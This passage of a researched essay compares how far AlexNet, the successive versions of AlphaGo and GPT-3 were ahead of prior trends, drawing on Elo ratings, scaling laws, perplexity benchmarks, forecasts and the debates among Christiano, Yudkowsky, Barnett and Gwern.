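In the week of 12 March 2013, Google bought DNNresearch, which Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever had set up in 2012. The Next Web's *Google acquires Canadian neural networks startup DNNresearch* (2013) describes it as a three-man team, and Understanding AI says that the founders had created the company to be hired through an acquisition. Google was therefore paying almost entirely for three people and their knowledge. The price was secret at the time, but Understanding AI puts it at $44 million.

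Google was interested in Hinton's work before the ImageNet contest, so the whole sum it paid for his company should not be treated as a response to the result. A deep network had already cut the errors of Google's voice-input system by 23%. Google had also recently given Hinton's group $600,000 for research on neural networks, according to the University of Toronto's *Google acquires U of T neural networks company*. AlexNet probably raised the price and hastened the deal.

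Other companies followed. The Chinese search company Baidu hired Andrew Ng, a well-known deep-learning researcher, in 2014. MIT Technology Review reported that Google, Facebook and Microsoft were also hiring specialists, sometimes from one another.

| Response | When | Months after Florence |
|---|---|---|
| Google buys DNNresearch | March 2013 | 5 |
| Other groups beat AlexNet's score | 2013 contest | About 12 |
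| "Vast majority" of contest entries use deep networks | 2013 contest | About 12 |
| R-CNN and similar work settle most doubts about generality | 2013–14 | 12–24 |
| "Almost all" contest teams use convolutional networks | 2014 contest | About 24 |

The figures for the contest are upper limits, since it ran only once a year.

The result got little press attention by comparison. The news agency AFP's *Google buys machine learning startup* (2013) came five months after the result and was about the purchase. PC Gamer's *The 2012 source code for AlexNet, the precursor to modern AI* says that AlexNet "didn't make much noise at the time". This is weak evidence because it comes from a gaming magazine looking back more than a decade later, but it fits with the rest. Neither Hsu nor Understanding AI mentions a reaction from any government.

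Investors do not seem to have foreseen what followed either. Nvidia made the graphics cards that AlexNet ran on, and the stock market valued the company at less than $10 billion in 2012. By 2024 it was worth more than $3 trillion. Much of that growth came from later developments that nobody could have predicted from an image contest, but the 2012 price reflected little expectation that neural networks would need enormous numbers of Nvidia's chips.

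## AlphaGo, 2015 to 2017

The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui in October 2015 was about three years ahead of the trend. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced two years later, was about ten years ahead. People who disagree about how surprising AlphaGo was are often thinking of different versions, and some measure playing strength in units that make the jump look much smaller.

### Why Go was hard for computers

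*Go-bot, Go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) describes a reliable method for programming a computer to play chess. The program lists its possible moves, the replies to them and the replies to those, as far ahead as the hardware allows. It then scores the resulting positions with a simple formula that mainly adds up the value of the pieces. Both steps fail in Go. A Go player has about 250 options per turn, compared with about 40 in chess, and a game lasts about 350 moves instead of about 50. Nobody could write a good scoring formula either. A queen is nearly always worth more than a pawn, but Go stones are all alike, and a stone's value depends on whether the opponent will eventually capture the group it belongs to.

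From about 2005, programmers got around the scoring problem with Monte Carlo tree search. The program plays random legal moves from a position until the game ends, repeats this many thousands of times and counts how often it wins. If move A leads to a win in 73% of these random games and move B in 54%, A is probably better. The program then gives more of its simulations to the promising moves, so it looks furthest ahead where the play seems best. Faster processors had made little difference to Go programs between about 2000 and 2006, but the new method made them useful again, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*.

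Go players measure the gap in strength between two players by the number of stones the weaker one must place on the board before the game to make it even. Amateur ranks rise from 30 kyu to 1 kyu and then from 1 dan to 7 dan, and neighbouring ranks differ by about one stone. Professionals have a separate scale, from 1 dan to 9 dan, with much smaller gaps between ranks. Programs could earn amateur ranks by playing people on KGS, an online Go server. Crazy Stone, one of the best programs, reached 5 dan there in January 2012 and 6 dan in March 2014. In 2013 it beat a top professional who gave it a four-stone head start.

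### How AlphaGo chose its moves

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two neural networks, which Silver and Hassabis (2016) describe in *AlphaGo*. The policy network predicts which moves in a position are worth considering, so the search can ignore most of the 250. The value network estimates who will win from a position, so the search does not have to follow every line of play to the end of the game.

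DeepMind first trained the policy network to predict the moves of expert human players, using 30 million of their moves, and it got 57% right. Versions of the network then played thousands of games against each other, and training adjusted the weights to make moves that had led to wins more likely. This trial-and-error training is called reinforcement learning. The value network learned to predict the winner from positions in such self-play games.

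During a match, AlphaGo simulated many continuations from the current position. The policy network suggested moves, the value network evaluated the resulting positions, and AlphaGo played the move that had done best in these simulations. Even without this search, the policy network could beat good programs that examined enormous numbers of positions.

### The matches

DeepMind first tested AlphaGo against the strongest Go programs. On a single machine, it won 494 of 495 games, and it won more than three-quarters of its games when it gave its opponents a four-stone head start. In October 2015, a more powerful version running on many machines beat Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional, 5–0. Brundage adds that Fan Hui won two of five informal games played with less thinking time, a detail press reports often left out. AlphaGo was clearly better than Fan Hui, but perhaps not by much.

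AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul between 9 and 15 March 2016. Lee won the fourth game, helped by his 78th move, which the program's networks had not predicted. An updated version called Master won 60 online games in a row against professionals around New Year 2017. In May it beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0.

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, starting with random moves and improving only by playing against itself. Silver and Hassabis (2017) report in *AlphaGo Zero* that after three days it beat the version that had played Lee 100 games to 0, and that after 40 days it was stronger than Master. It used one network instead of two and no longer needed fast simulated games to judge a position.

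Grace (2020) estimates in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that Go programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman level, which she dates to 2017. They were in the amateur ranks for almost all of that time. AlphaGo took 19 months to go from beating a low-ranked professional to beating the best player in the world.

### The trend before AlphaGo

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, by Grace, collected the records of Go programs in 2013, so knowledge of AlphaGo could not have influenced its trend. Grace found that programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. Some of her evidence comes from the Ing Challenge, in which the best program of the year played strong teenagers and received a handicap. Progress there averaged a little under a stone a year, but it was uneven. The record handicap fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year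 and did not change in three other years. The program Zen, which played people on the Go server KGS from 2009, gained close to one rank a year.

This record is far better than the two contests before AlexNet, but it has weaknesses. Early programs rarely played in human tournaments, so estimates of their strength are partly guesswork. Hardware also varied a lot. Computer-go.info notes that programs at one event in November 2014 ran on laptops with two processor cores, while AlphaGo used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics cards against Fan Hui.

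To compare AlphaGo with this trend, we need a rating scale that also covers the older programs. DeepMind published Elo ratings, on which a 200-point lead means the stronger player should win about three games in four. Its chart shows Crazy Stone at about 1,900 and AlphaGo Zero above 5,000.

### Christiano's estimate

In 2021, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated the size of AlphaGo's jump in a debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects progress to come in sudden leaps. Christiano began by arguing that AlphaGo's victory over the best humans was not much of a discontinuity. Programs had reached 4 or 5 dan by 2012, and about four years later the version that beat Fan Hui was 4 or 5 stones stronger. He attributed one of those stones to extra computing power during play.

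He thought the later progress was more impressive. The best system had gained about 8 more stones, and he initially thought this put it 5 or 6 years ahead of trend. He called this system AlphaZero, but the paper he linked to describes AlphaGo Zero. AlphaZero was a later program that also played chess.

He then redid the calculation in Elo. He assumed that earlier progress was about 200 points a year and that the later system was about 3,200 points above the 2012 level. That improvement would have taken 3,200 ÷ 200 = 16 years at the old rate but took 5, so the system was 11 years ahead. He subtracted at least 2 years for extra hardware during play, and thought the figure should be lower still because ratings based on a program's games against its own earlier versions tend to exaggerate differences at the top of the scale. This gave 7 to 9 years, but he later edited the message to give an overall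 best guess of about 10. He did not explain the increase, and the corrections he lists would give 9 or less.

The table applies the same arithmetic to the earlier versions, starting from Crazy Stone's rating of 1,900, taken as the 2012 level. It shows the results for gains of 200 points a year, which is Christiano's figure, and 230 points a year, which is DeepMind's conversion for one stone.

| Version | First major result | Elo | Points above 1,900 | Years since 2012 | Years ahead at 200 a year | Years ahead at 230 a year |
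|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Played Fan Hui | October 2015 | 3,144 | 1,244 | 3 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Played Lee Sedol | March 2016 | 3,739 | 1,839 | 4 | 5.2 | 4.0 |
| Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | 2,958 | 5 | 9.8 | 7.9 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 | 3,285 | 5 | 11.4 | 9.3 |

Using 2012 as the starting date makes little difference. DeepMind ran its tests in 2015 and may have used a newer version of Crazy Stone. If so, the programs of 2012 were probably about one rank weaker, and every lead in the table should be about a year longer.

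AlexNet's four-year lead over the earlier trend should be compared with the roughly three-year lead of the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui, because each was the first appearance of a new method. AlphaGo Zero's ten-year lead is not directly comparable, since it came after two more years of work by the same team. ImageNet's winners also kept improving after 2012, and the 2015 winner was about 18 years ahead of the pre-AlexNet trend on the logarithmic scale.

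### Stones or Elo

Yudkowsky objected to measuring in stones. He suspected that someone could pick a unit in hindsight that made the result seem predictable, and he wanted to know whether professional ranks were as close together in Elo as they were in stones. Christiano replied that by a stone he meant a fixed number of Elo points, equal to the gap between neighbouring amateur ranks, and that the one-stone-a-year chart was older than AlphaGo.

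Yudkowsky was right on the narrow question, because a handicap stone is worth more Elo at higher levels of play. DeepMind estimated that the version that played Lee could give the Fan Hui version a three-stone handicap, and that Master was three stones stronger than the Lee version. The Elo gaps were 595 and 1,119 points, or about 200 and 370 per stone. This makes sense if stronger players are better at turning a small advantage into a win.

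However, this supports Christiano's first, lower estimate. The 30-year record is measured in stones, so extending it at 200 Elo a year assumes that the older programs would have gained less than a stone a year once they reached professional level. If they had kept gaining one stone a year, their Elo would have risen at an increasing rate. On that assumption, the Fan Hui version was 1 or 2 years ahead of the trend, the Lee version 3 or 4, and Master 5 or 6. No earlier program had reached professional level, so there is no data to show how the trend would have continued.

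The jump looks even smaller when measured in human ranks. Computer-go.info treats a 9-dan professional as three stones stronger than a 6-dan amateur. If programs gained one stone a year from Crazy Stone's rank of 5 dan in January 2012, they should have reached the level of a top professional in January 2016, two months before AlphaGo beat Lee. Starting instead from Crazy Stone's rank of 6 dan in March 2014 gives March 2017. AlphaGo's win was therefore either about on schedule or a year early.

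Yudkowsky had given a very different figure on the day DeepMind announced the Fan Hui result, when he wrote that it was "at least one decade faster than trend" and attributed this observation to DeepMind's paper. But the decade Silver and colleagues mentioned referred to people's expectations, and that version of AlphaGo was about three years ahead of the trend. Five years later, Christiano reached a figure close to Yudkowsky's, but he was measuring a system that did not exist when Yudkowsky wrote.

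### Hardware, data and team size

Brundage argues for adjusting the figures because AlphaGo's strength depended so much on its hardware. DeepMind tested the program on different machines, allowing two seconds per move. The largest set-up had 1,920 processors and 280 graphics cards. Brundage found no earlier Go program that used more than about 36 processors, although the largest version of Facebook's Darkforest used 64 graphics cards.

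| Processors | Graphics cards | Elo | Years ahead of trend (200 a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 | 2,181 | −1.6 |
| 48 | 2 | 2,738 | 1.2 |
| 48 | 8 | 2,890 | 2.0 |
| 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 | 3.2 |
| 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 | 3.3 |

With a single graphics card, AlphaGo was behind the trend. But adding a second card raised its rating by 557 points, more than half of the total gain from hardware, while going from 8 cards to 280 added only 278 points. One card was probably too slow to run the networks for a search of that size. Two graphics cards were modest hardware in 2015, since AlexNet had used two in 2012. A fair adjustment for hardware therefore reduces the Fan Hui version's lead from about three years to one or two.

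The hardware used during play explains even less of the later progress. Much of the computing had moved to training, and Master and AlphaGo Zero each played on one machine with four of Google's specialised AI chips. AlphaGo Zero used a small fraction of the electricity the Fan Hui version had needed.

Brundage's argument is weakest on data. He suggested that DeepMind's collection of games from KGS might have given it an advantage. But *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (Tian and Zhu, 2015) describes Darkforest, which was trained on about 170,000 publicly downloadable games from the same server. AlphaGo Zero then did better with no human games. Before the Lee match, Brundage had written that success through self-play alone would be a reason to think more highly of the method.

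His point about the team is stronger. Between 15 and 20 people worked on AlphaGo, while Grace found that individuals, pairs or university groups had written most Go programs. The trend of one stone a year reflects the progress of small teams, and nobody had measured what a large team could do.

### Early signs

The clearest public warning came in December 2014, ten months before the Fan Hui match, when two groups independently showed that neural networks could choose good Go moves. *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (Clark and Storkey, 2014), from the University of Edinburgh, reports that a network predicted up to 44% of experts' moves. The network consistently beat GNU Go, an older program without Monte Carlo search, and won some games against Fuego, which used it.

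*Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) reported better results. Its network predicted 55% of expert moves, won 97% of its games against GNU Go and, without searching, matched a strong program that simulated two million positions per move. Its four authors included David Silver and Aja Huang of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's builders. A University of Alberta timeline of AlphaGo starts its technical history with these two papers.

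Silver and Hassabis compare AlphaGo's 57% accuracy at predicting human moves with a previous record of 44%. They omit the 55% that DeepMind's own researchers had published a year earlier, so the policy network was a smaller advance than their comparison suggests. The big advances after 2014 were the value network, training by self-play and the combination of both with search.

Other programmers were also using neural networks to play Go. Facebook's Yuandong Tian and Yan Zhu began Darkforest in May 2015. They trained it to predict the next three moves instead of one, which barely improved its accuracy but made it much harder to beat. Without search, their best network won 73% of its games against the program Pachi at a demanding setting, compared with 11% for the network built by Maddison and colleagues. With search added, Darkforest reached a stable 5 dan on KGS. Brundage reports that it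 had gained 2 or 3 ranks in a few months, and that an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016, apparently because of neural networks.

These programs narrow the gap a little. With a 7-dan program from January 2016 as the next best system, AlphaGo's lead would have been about a stone smaller than DeepMind's chart showed. But Darkforest, at 5 dan, had only matched the leading programs of the day, and Tian and Zhu excluded AlphaGo from that comparison. The rest of the field was still below the one-stone-a-year line, which by then had reached about 9 dan.

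### Forecasts

Go forecasts are much better documented than the expectations of vision researchers before AlexNet. Several people gave a date or a probability.

| Forecaster | When | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* article | 1997 | A hundred years, perhaps longer | 19 years |
| Hiroshi Yamashita, Go programmer | 2011 | Superhuman play in 4 years | About 5 years |
| Rémi Coulom, author of Crazy Stone | 2014 | About 10 years | About 2 years |
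| Michael Bowling, games researcher | Early 2015 | At most 5 years | About 1 year |
| Metaculus, a forecasting site | Before the Fan Hui news | About 30% that an AI would beat a top player in 2016 | It happened in March |
| Metaculus | Before the Lee match | 64% that AlphaGo would win | It won |

The newspaper forecast came two months after a computer had beaten the world chess champion. Wei's *Notch one more for computers* reproduces it at second hand. Yamashita's forecast was the only one in the table that extended a measured trend. He expected superhuman play sooner than it came, whereas AlphaGo's reputation suggests an error in the other direction. He was also a little lucky, because progress slowed after 2011, and Brundage thinks that Yamashita would probably have changed his forecast if he had repeated the exercise in early 2015.

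People usually quote Coulom's forecast of a decade as the expert view. He pioneered the tree search that nearly all Go programs used and knew as much about those programs as anyone, so his mistake is real evidence that some specialists were surprised. But Brundage and others had publicly called him too pessimistic well before DeepMind's announcement. Brundage also relays a report that experts at a meeting on game AI, about a year earlier, generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress. DeepMind was making such an effort at the time.

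In July 2014, Schaeffer and colleagues, who had helped to write Fuego, published an article on the future of computer Go. They correctly expected programs to play as well as the best humans "eventually", but gave no date. They thought this would come from adding a little Go knowledge to random simulations. The article does not mention neural networks, which Maddison and Clark applied to Go in papers five months later and which AlphaGo would use.

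The Metaculus figures slightly overstate its forecasters' foresight. Hassabis had already hinted at a breakthrough when the question opened, so the 30% forecast was not based on the trend alone. It rose to about 90% after the Fan Hui news. The forecast for the Lee match was lower, at 64%, because it covered only that match, while the other question counted a win by any program over a top player at any time in 2016. Lee said before the match that he was confident he would win.

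AlphaGo's builders knew far more than anyone else, but they were not certain it would beat Lee. When DeepMind's Aja Huang announced the Fan Hui result to other Go programmers, he said the Lee match would show whether a program was stronger than any human. Brundage extended the published hardware chart to the longer thinking times of the Lee match and found that extra computing might be enough to reach Lee's rating of around 3,500. The day before the match, he concluded that AlphaGo had a very good chance of winning. The version that played was rated 3,739. Its lead over Lee implies winning about 80% of games, and AlphaGo won four out of five.

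### How quickly others responded

The months in the table run from 27 January 2016, when DeepMind announced the Fan Hui result.

| Response | When | Months after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea announces an AI research programme | 17 March 2016 | Less than 2 |
| Other companies' programs win some games against top professionals | By 2017 | 12–23 |
| China publishes a national AI plan | July 2017 | 18 |
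| Leela Zero, an open version of AlphaGo Zero, appears | 25 October 2017 | 21 |
| DeepMind releases a tool for studying openings | December 2017 | 22 |

The first people to reply on the programmers' mailing list offered congratulations and a guess that AlphaGo would rank 9 dan on KGS, and none of them questioned the result. Darkforest later finished second in a major computer tournament in 2016, according to *FML-based Prediction Agent and Its Application to Game of Go* (2017), and the Japanese media company Dwango sponsored a neural-network version of Zen.

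By 2017, Zen and Fine Art, a program from the Chinese technology company Tencent, could sometimes beat very strong professionals. Other groups therefore took one to two years to match the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, compared with about one year to match AlexNet. DeepMind never released AlphaGo, so the other groups had to work from its papers. By the time they caught up, DeepMind had Master and AlphaGo Zero.

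AlphaGo Zero was easier to copy in principle, because its method needed no human games and no expert knowledge of Go. The Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto released Leela Zero, a free program based on this method, one week after DeepMind's announcement. The release was only the start of the attempt, because a program that knows only the rules has to play a huge number of games against itself before it becomes strong.

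Professional players began to learn from AlphaGo before they could use a comparable program themselves. Fan Hui joined DeepMind as an adviser after his defeat. Ke Jie said, after Master beat him online, that computers were telling humans their tactics were "completely wrong". In May 2017 DeepMind published 50 games AlphaGo had played against itself, and that December it released a tool covering 6,000 openings. Players could copy moves from the published games, but they could not get an analysis of their own positions until strong programs such as Leela Zero became available.

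Governments did not visibly react to AlexNet, but they did react to AlphaGo. On 17 March 2016, two days after the last game in Seoul, South Korea announced that it would spend 1 trillion won, about $860 million, on AI over five years. President Park Geun-hye said that the "AlphaGo shock" had taught the country the importance of AI before it was too late. Officials could hardly have designed a five-year programme in the eight days since the first game, so the match probably explains the programme's timing and public support better than its existence.

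AlphaGo may have made China's 2017 AI plan more ambitious or more urgent, but it did not start China's interest in AI. The government had named AI as a priority in July 2015, in a policy for spreading internet technology through the economy, three months before AlphaGo played Fan Hui. The State Council published the later plan, which aimed to make China the world leader in AI by 2030, in July 2017, two months after AlphaGo defeated Ke Jie in the Chinese town of Wuzhen.

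## GPT-3, 2020 to 2022

GPT-3 was one or two years ahead of the trend at predicting text. AlexNet had been about four years ahead of trend in its field, and the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui about three. Some of GPT-3's skills were more surprising than its overall score, because smaller models had barely had them and nobody seems to have forecast when they would appear. Most of the public and most governments took little notice until OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was easier to use, in November 2022.

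### Next-word prediction and few-shot prompting

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that came next in a real passage. Because the text already contains the right answer, nobody has to label it, and developers can use enormous amounts of writing from the web. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens.

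The standard measure of error is the loss:

loss = average of −ln(p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 20 is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among 20 equally likely options.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, gave GPT-3 almost the same design as its predecessor, GPT-2, but made it more than 100 times larger. Researchers usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it, or training it further on thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues instead used few-shot prompting, which means putting solved examples, typically 10 to 100, into the model's input, followed by an unsolved one. For translation, these might be English sentences with their French versions, followed by an English sentence alone. The model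 then continues the pattern. Its weights stay the same, so it can switch to another task as soon as somebody types in different examples.

GPT-3 was tested without fine-tuning, and most of its scores were not records. On SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, it scored 71.8 with few-shot prompting, slightly above a fine-tuned model from 2018 (69.0) and far below the best fine-tuned system (89.0). It did no better than chance on one of those tests, which involves judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. But it set a record on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, with 71.2% against 68.0% for the best fine-tuned system.

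### The scaling laws

OpenAI had good evidence that a much larger model would predict text better. In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported on models that ranged in size from 768 weights to 1.5 billion. The weights of a language model are usually known as its parameters. Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss L fell along a smooth curve as the number of parameters N grew:

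L(N) = (N_c ÷ N)^0.076, where N_c ≈ 8.8 × 10¹³

Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by 0.84. The formula gives a loss of 2.30 for GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters and 1.60 for GPT-3's 175 billion. However, it applies to models that have plenty of data and train until they stop improving, and GPT-3 stopped earlier. A second formula, for training compute C, is a fairer test:

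L(C) = (C_c ÷ C)^0.050, where C_c ≈ 3.1 × 10⁸

Compute is in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 8.64 × 10¹⁹ calculations. Training GPT-3 took about 3,640 of them, so the formula gives a loss of 1.76. The independent writer Gwern Branwen gets 1.73 from the curve in the GPT-3 paper, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay he began in 2020. The two curves are based on different collections of text, so the agreement is partly luck. But Brown and colleagues found that results departed at most slightly from the power law when they extended its range a hundredfold.

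Gwern also wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73. He appears to have mixed units. The 3.3 is in bits, which use base-2 logarithms, while the 1.73 uses natural logarithms. GPT-2's loss was 2.30 in natural logarithms, so the loss fell by about a quarter.

Kaplan and colleagues also concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about five times larger and train it on only about twice as much data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits this advice with leading to models as large as GPT-3.

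The same equations gave OpenAI a reason for caution. The recommended amount of data grows so slowly with compute that the predicted loss eventually falls below what that much data should allow. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that this would happen at roughly 10,000 petaflop/s-days, with a possible error of a factor of ten in either direction, and expected their laws to break down at or before that point. GPT-3 used about a third of the estimated compute, so the trend could have ended before reaching GPT-3's scale.

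### How large the jump was

The largest earlier model of the same general kind was Microsoft's Turing-NLG, which had 17 billion parameters and came out in February 2020. GPT-3, which OpenAI published in late May, had ten times as many. Model sizes had already been growing roughly tenfold a year, according to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). At that rate, a tenfold increase would have taken a year, but GPT-3 came just over three months after Turing-NLG, so it was about 0.7 years ahead of trend.

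Comparing GPT-3 with that growth rate is slightly circular, because the rate was calculated partly from GPT-3. An alternative is to start from 2017, when the first transformer, the type of network all these models use, had 213 million parameters. From then until Turing-NLG, the largest models grew about fivefold a year. GPT-3 was about 1.1 years ahead of that trend.

GPT-3's compute was less remarkable. Gwern points out that it was only about twice OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind had announced two and a half years earlier. Compute on this scale was new for a language model, but other kinds of AI had already used it.

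The best-documented measure of performance is perplexity on Penn Treebank, a collection of text that researchers had used for decades. GPT-2 scored 35.8 in 2019, and GPT-3 scored 20.5. Matthew Barnett, who wrote forecasting questions about AI, charted the earlier results in 2021 and judged that GPT-3 was a discontinuity but "not a very shocking one". He thought ordinary progress would have taken one or two more years to reach the same score. If he measured from GPT-2, his estimate implies that perplexity had been falling by about 16% to 22% a year.

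Penn Treebank is useful for testing GPT-3 because it predates the modern internet, whereas Brown and colleagues left out several other tests because GPT-3's training data contained their text. But the benchmark is less reliable for tracking progress over time, because some models were trained only on its own small collection of text and others on vast amounts of outside text. The record for any year depends on whether models trained on outside text are counted.

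The results are more uneven on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Between September 2019 and February 2020, a doubling of model size had raised the record by only 1.5 points, to 68.0%. GPT-3 scored 76.2% without examples, about 2 years earlier than that rate would predict, and 86.4% with them, almost 5 years earlier. But the rate comes from two results five months apart, so it is even less reliable than the trend before AlexNet. The higher score also depended heavily on the prompting. The examples showed the model that the answer was always a single word, and with them even a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 beat Turing-NLG, the previous record holder. Developers could have used the same prompting with earlier models.

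| Measure | Previous best | GPT-3 | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, at tenfold growth a year | 17 billion | 175 billion | 0.7 |
| Parameters, at the 2017–2020 rate | 17 billion | 175 billion | 1.1 |
| Penn Treebank perplexity, Barnett's estimate | 35.8 (GPT-2) | 20.5 | 1–2 |
| LAMBADA, no examples | 68.0% | 76.2% | 2.0 |
| LAMBADA, with examples | 68.0% | 86.4% | 4.8 |

Barnett's estimate is the best one to compare with the other AI results because it measures performance and is based on a longer record than the LAMBADA figures.

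### Skills that appeared abruptly

Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 in eight sizes and gave every version the same tests. The most striking result was on three-digit addition. According to Ganguli and colleagues, every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, the version with 13 billion got 8%, and the full model got 80%.

The full model had probably not memorised the answers. Brown and colleagues searched its training data for the 2,000 addition problems in their test and found only 17 of them. The model's mistakes also suggested that it was calculating, since it often failed to carry a 1, as a person doing the sum might. Its accuracy fell from 100% on two-digit numbers to about 25% on four-digit numbers and 10% on five-digit numbers.

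Other skills improved more gradually. In one experiment, about 80 Americans per version of the model tried to tell its short news articles from real ones. They were right 76% of the time with the smallest version, 55% with the 13-billion-parameter version and 52% with the full model. Guessing would give 50%. Average accuracy over 42 benchmarks also rose smoothly with model size.

The improvement in addition may not have been abrupt. Brown and colleagues trained no models between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so scores might have risen steadily across that gap. At the growth rate of tenfold a year, the gap corresponds to about 1.1 years of progress, so a forecaster watching successive record-sized models could have seen the score go from 8% to 80% in little more than a year. Nobody can say how many years ahead of trend this was, because researchers had no record of earlier models'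 scores from which to project a trend.

### Barnett, Gwern and Christiano on perplexity

Barnett's estimate started an argument about whether perplexity was worth forecasting. He had suggested that GPT-3 impressed people mainly because OpenAI was good at marketing. Gwern replied that OpenAI had only posted a paper, without a blog post or tweet, and Barnett withdrew the word "marketing".

Gwern mainly objected that no one can tell from perplexity which abilities a model will have. A forecaster could extend the trend to predict next year's score, but not the score at which a model would learn from examples, write useful programs or earn enough to pay for its successor. He asked Barnett for a link to anyone who, in 2018, had predicted both what a model of GPT-2's size would do and that a larger one would be capable of few-shot learning. Barnett had none. Gwern also argued that trends continue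 only because people keep developing new methods.

Barnett answered that he was making a claim about predictability, and that GPT-3 could be both predictable and interesting. He also said perplexity was more closely tied to useful abilities than Gwern implied. When Google researchers asked people to rate how sensible and specific a chatbot's replies were, the ratings rose almost in a straight line as perplexity fell. He accepted that arithmetic might be an exception, but expected such exceptions to be rare. When Eliezer Yudkowsky took Gwern's side, Barnett challenged him to name a measurable skill and bet on a jump in it. Barnett also said that failing to forecast GPT-3's abilities would not count against people who trust trends unless they had predicted that those abilities would not appear.

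Paul Christiano, who had debated AlphaGo's lead with Yudkowsky, largely agreed with Barnett but rejected the idea that marketing explained the excitement. He thought people were surprised by how clever large models seemed. In his view, GPT-3 mattered because it showed that the trends would continue, when pessimists with weak arguments had expected them to break. He said people usually extrapolate from results on the tasks they care about, not from perplexity. He was willing to predict benchmark scores and how much people would pay for AI, and asked opponents who thought those were the wrong measures to propose better ones.

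Barnett's one or two years is a reasonable estimate of how far ahead GPT-3 was on a standard benchmark. Gwern is right that the figure would have been little help to someone deciding in 2019 whether to build a business on the next model. The GPT-3 paper supports both of them, since average performance rose smoothly while performance on addition did not. But neither side had written down a forecast of particular skills before May 2020, so the exchange is stronger evidence that people had made little effort to predict those skills than that predicting them was impossible.

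### Whether the choice of metric creates the jumps

Researchers call an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that such jumps in ability could be a "mirage" created by how researchers score the models' answers. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reviews their argument and the replies.

The addition test shows how this could happen. An answer counts only if every digit is right. If the model gets each digit of a three-digit answer right with probability q, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability q³. The reported scores were under 1% for the small versions, 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion, which would require q to be below 22%, 43% and 93% respectively. On these figures, q rises by at least 9 percentage points per doubling in size between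 2.7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and by about 13 points per doubling from there to 175 billion. That is a much steadier rise than the one in the scores. The calculation is only illustrative, because many of the answers have four digits and errors in neighbouring digits probably tend to occur together.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) had already tested whether all-or-nothing scoring caused the jumps. It rescored three tasks that require written answers, using several measures that give partial credit, and the jumps remained under every measure. This is good evidence that exact matching is not the whole explanation, although three tasks are too few to show how often it matters.

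*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) criticises the smoother measures. One is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. Suppose a multiple-choice test has four options and the correct one is equally likely to be in any position. A model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, while one that always gives the first option 70% and the others 10% each averages 1.02. Neither has learned anything about the questions, yet a model that switched from the uneven probabilities to the even ones would appear to improve. A smooth curve may therefore include improvements unrelated to the skill being tested.

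The paper proposes plotting abilities against loss instead of model size. It reports that some abilities appear only once the loss falls below a certain point, even with continuous measures. It calls an ability emergent if only models with a lower loss have it.

In 2024, Lu and colleagues separately objected that the supposedly emergent abilities come from few-shot prompting combined with memory and knowledge of language. If they are right, the explanation changes, but the skills were still just as new to users.

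Researchers had still not agreed on a definition of emergent abilities by 2025. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability counts as emergent if it jumps on an all-or-nothing measure but improves steadily on a finer one.

Whether GPT-3's jump in arithmetic was surprising depends on what people were tracking. A model that gets 43% of the digits right is of little use to someone who needs correct sums, so for them the jump is real. A researcher who had recorded accuracy digit by digit might still have predicted it. Digit-by-digit accuracy is therefore most useful before a jump, but no one seems to have published it for arithmetic before GPT-3.

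### Who expected GPT-3

GPT-3's builders had the best grounds for confidence. Kaplan and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, co-wrote both the scaling-law paper and the GPT-3 paper. Ilya Sutskever, who also co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, had bet on larger networks and more data before AlexNet. Based on results from models a hundred times smaller, OpenAI spent several million dollars training GPT-3, according to an estimate cited by Ganguli and colleagues.

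They were less sure about what the model would be able to do. Brown and colleagues called it "plausible" that few-shot learning would improve with scale and presented GPT-3 as a test of that idea. Kaplan and colleagues had warned that smooth improvement in the loss might hide qualitative changes in what a model could do, much as steady economic growth reveals little about the technologies behind it. The builders thus expected some of the model's skills to surprise them.

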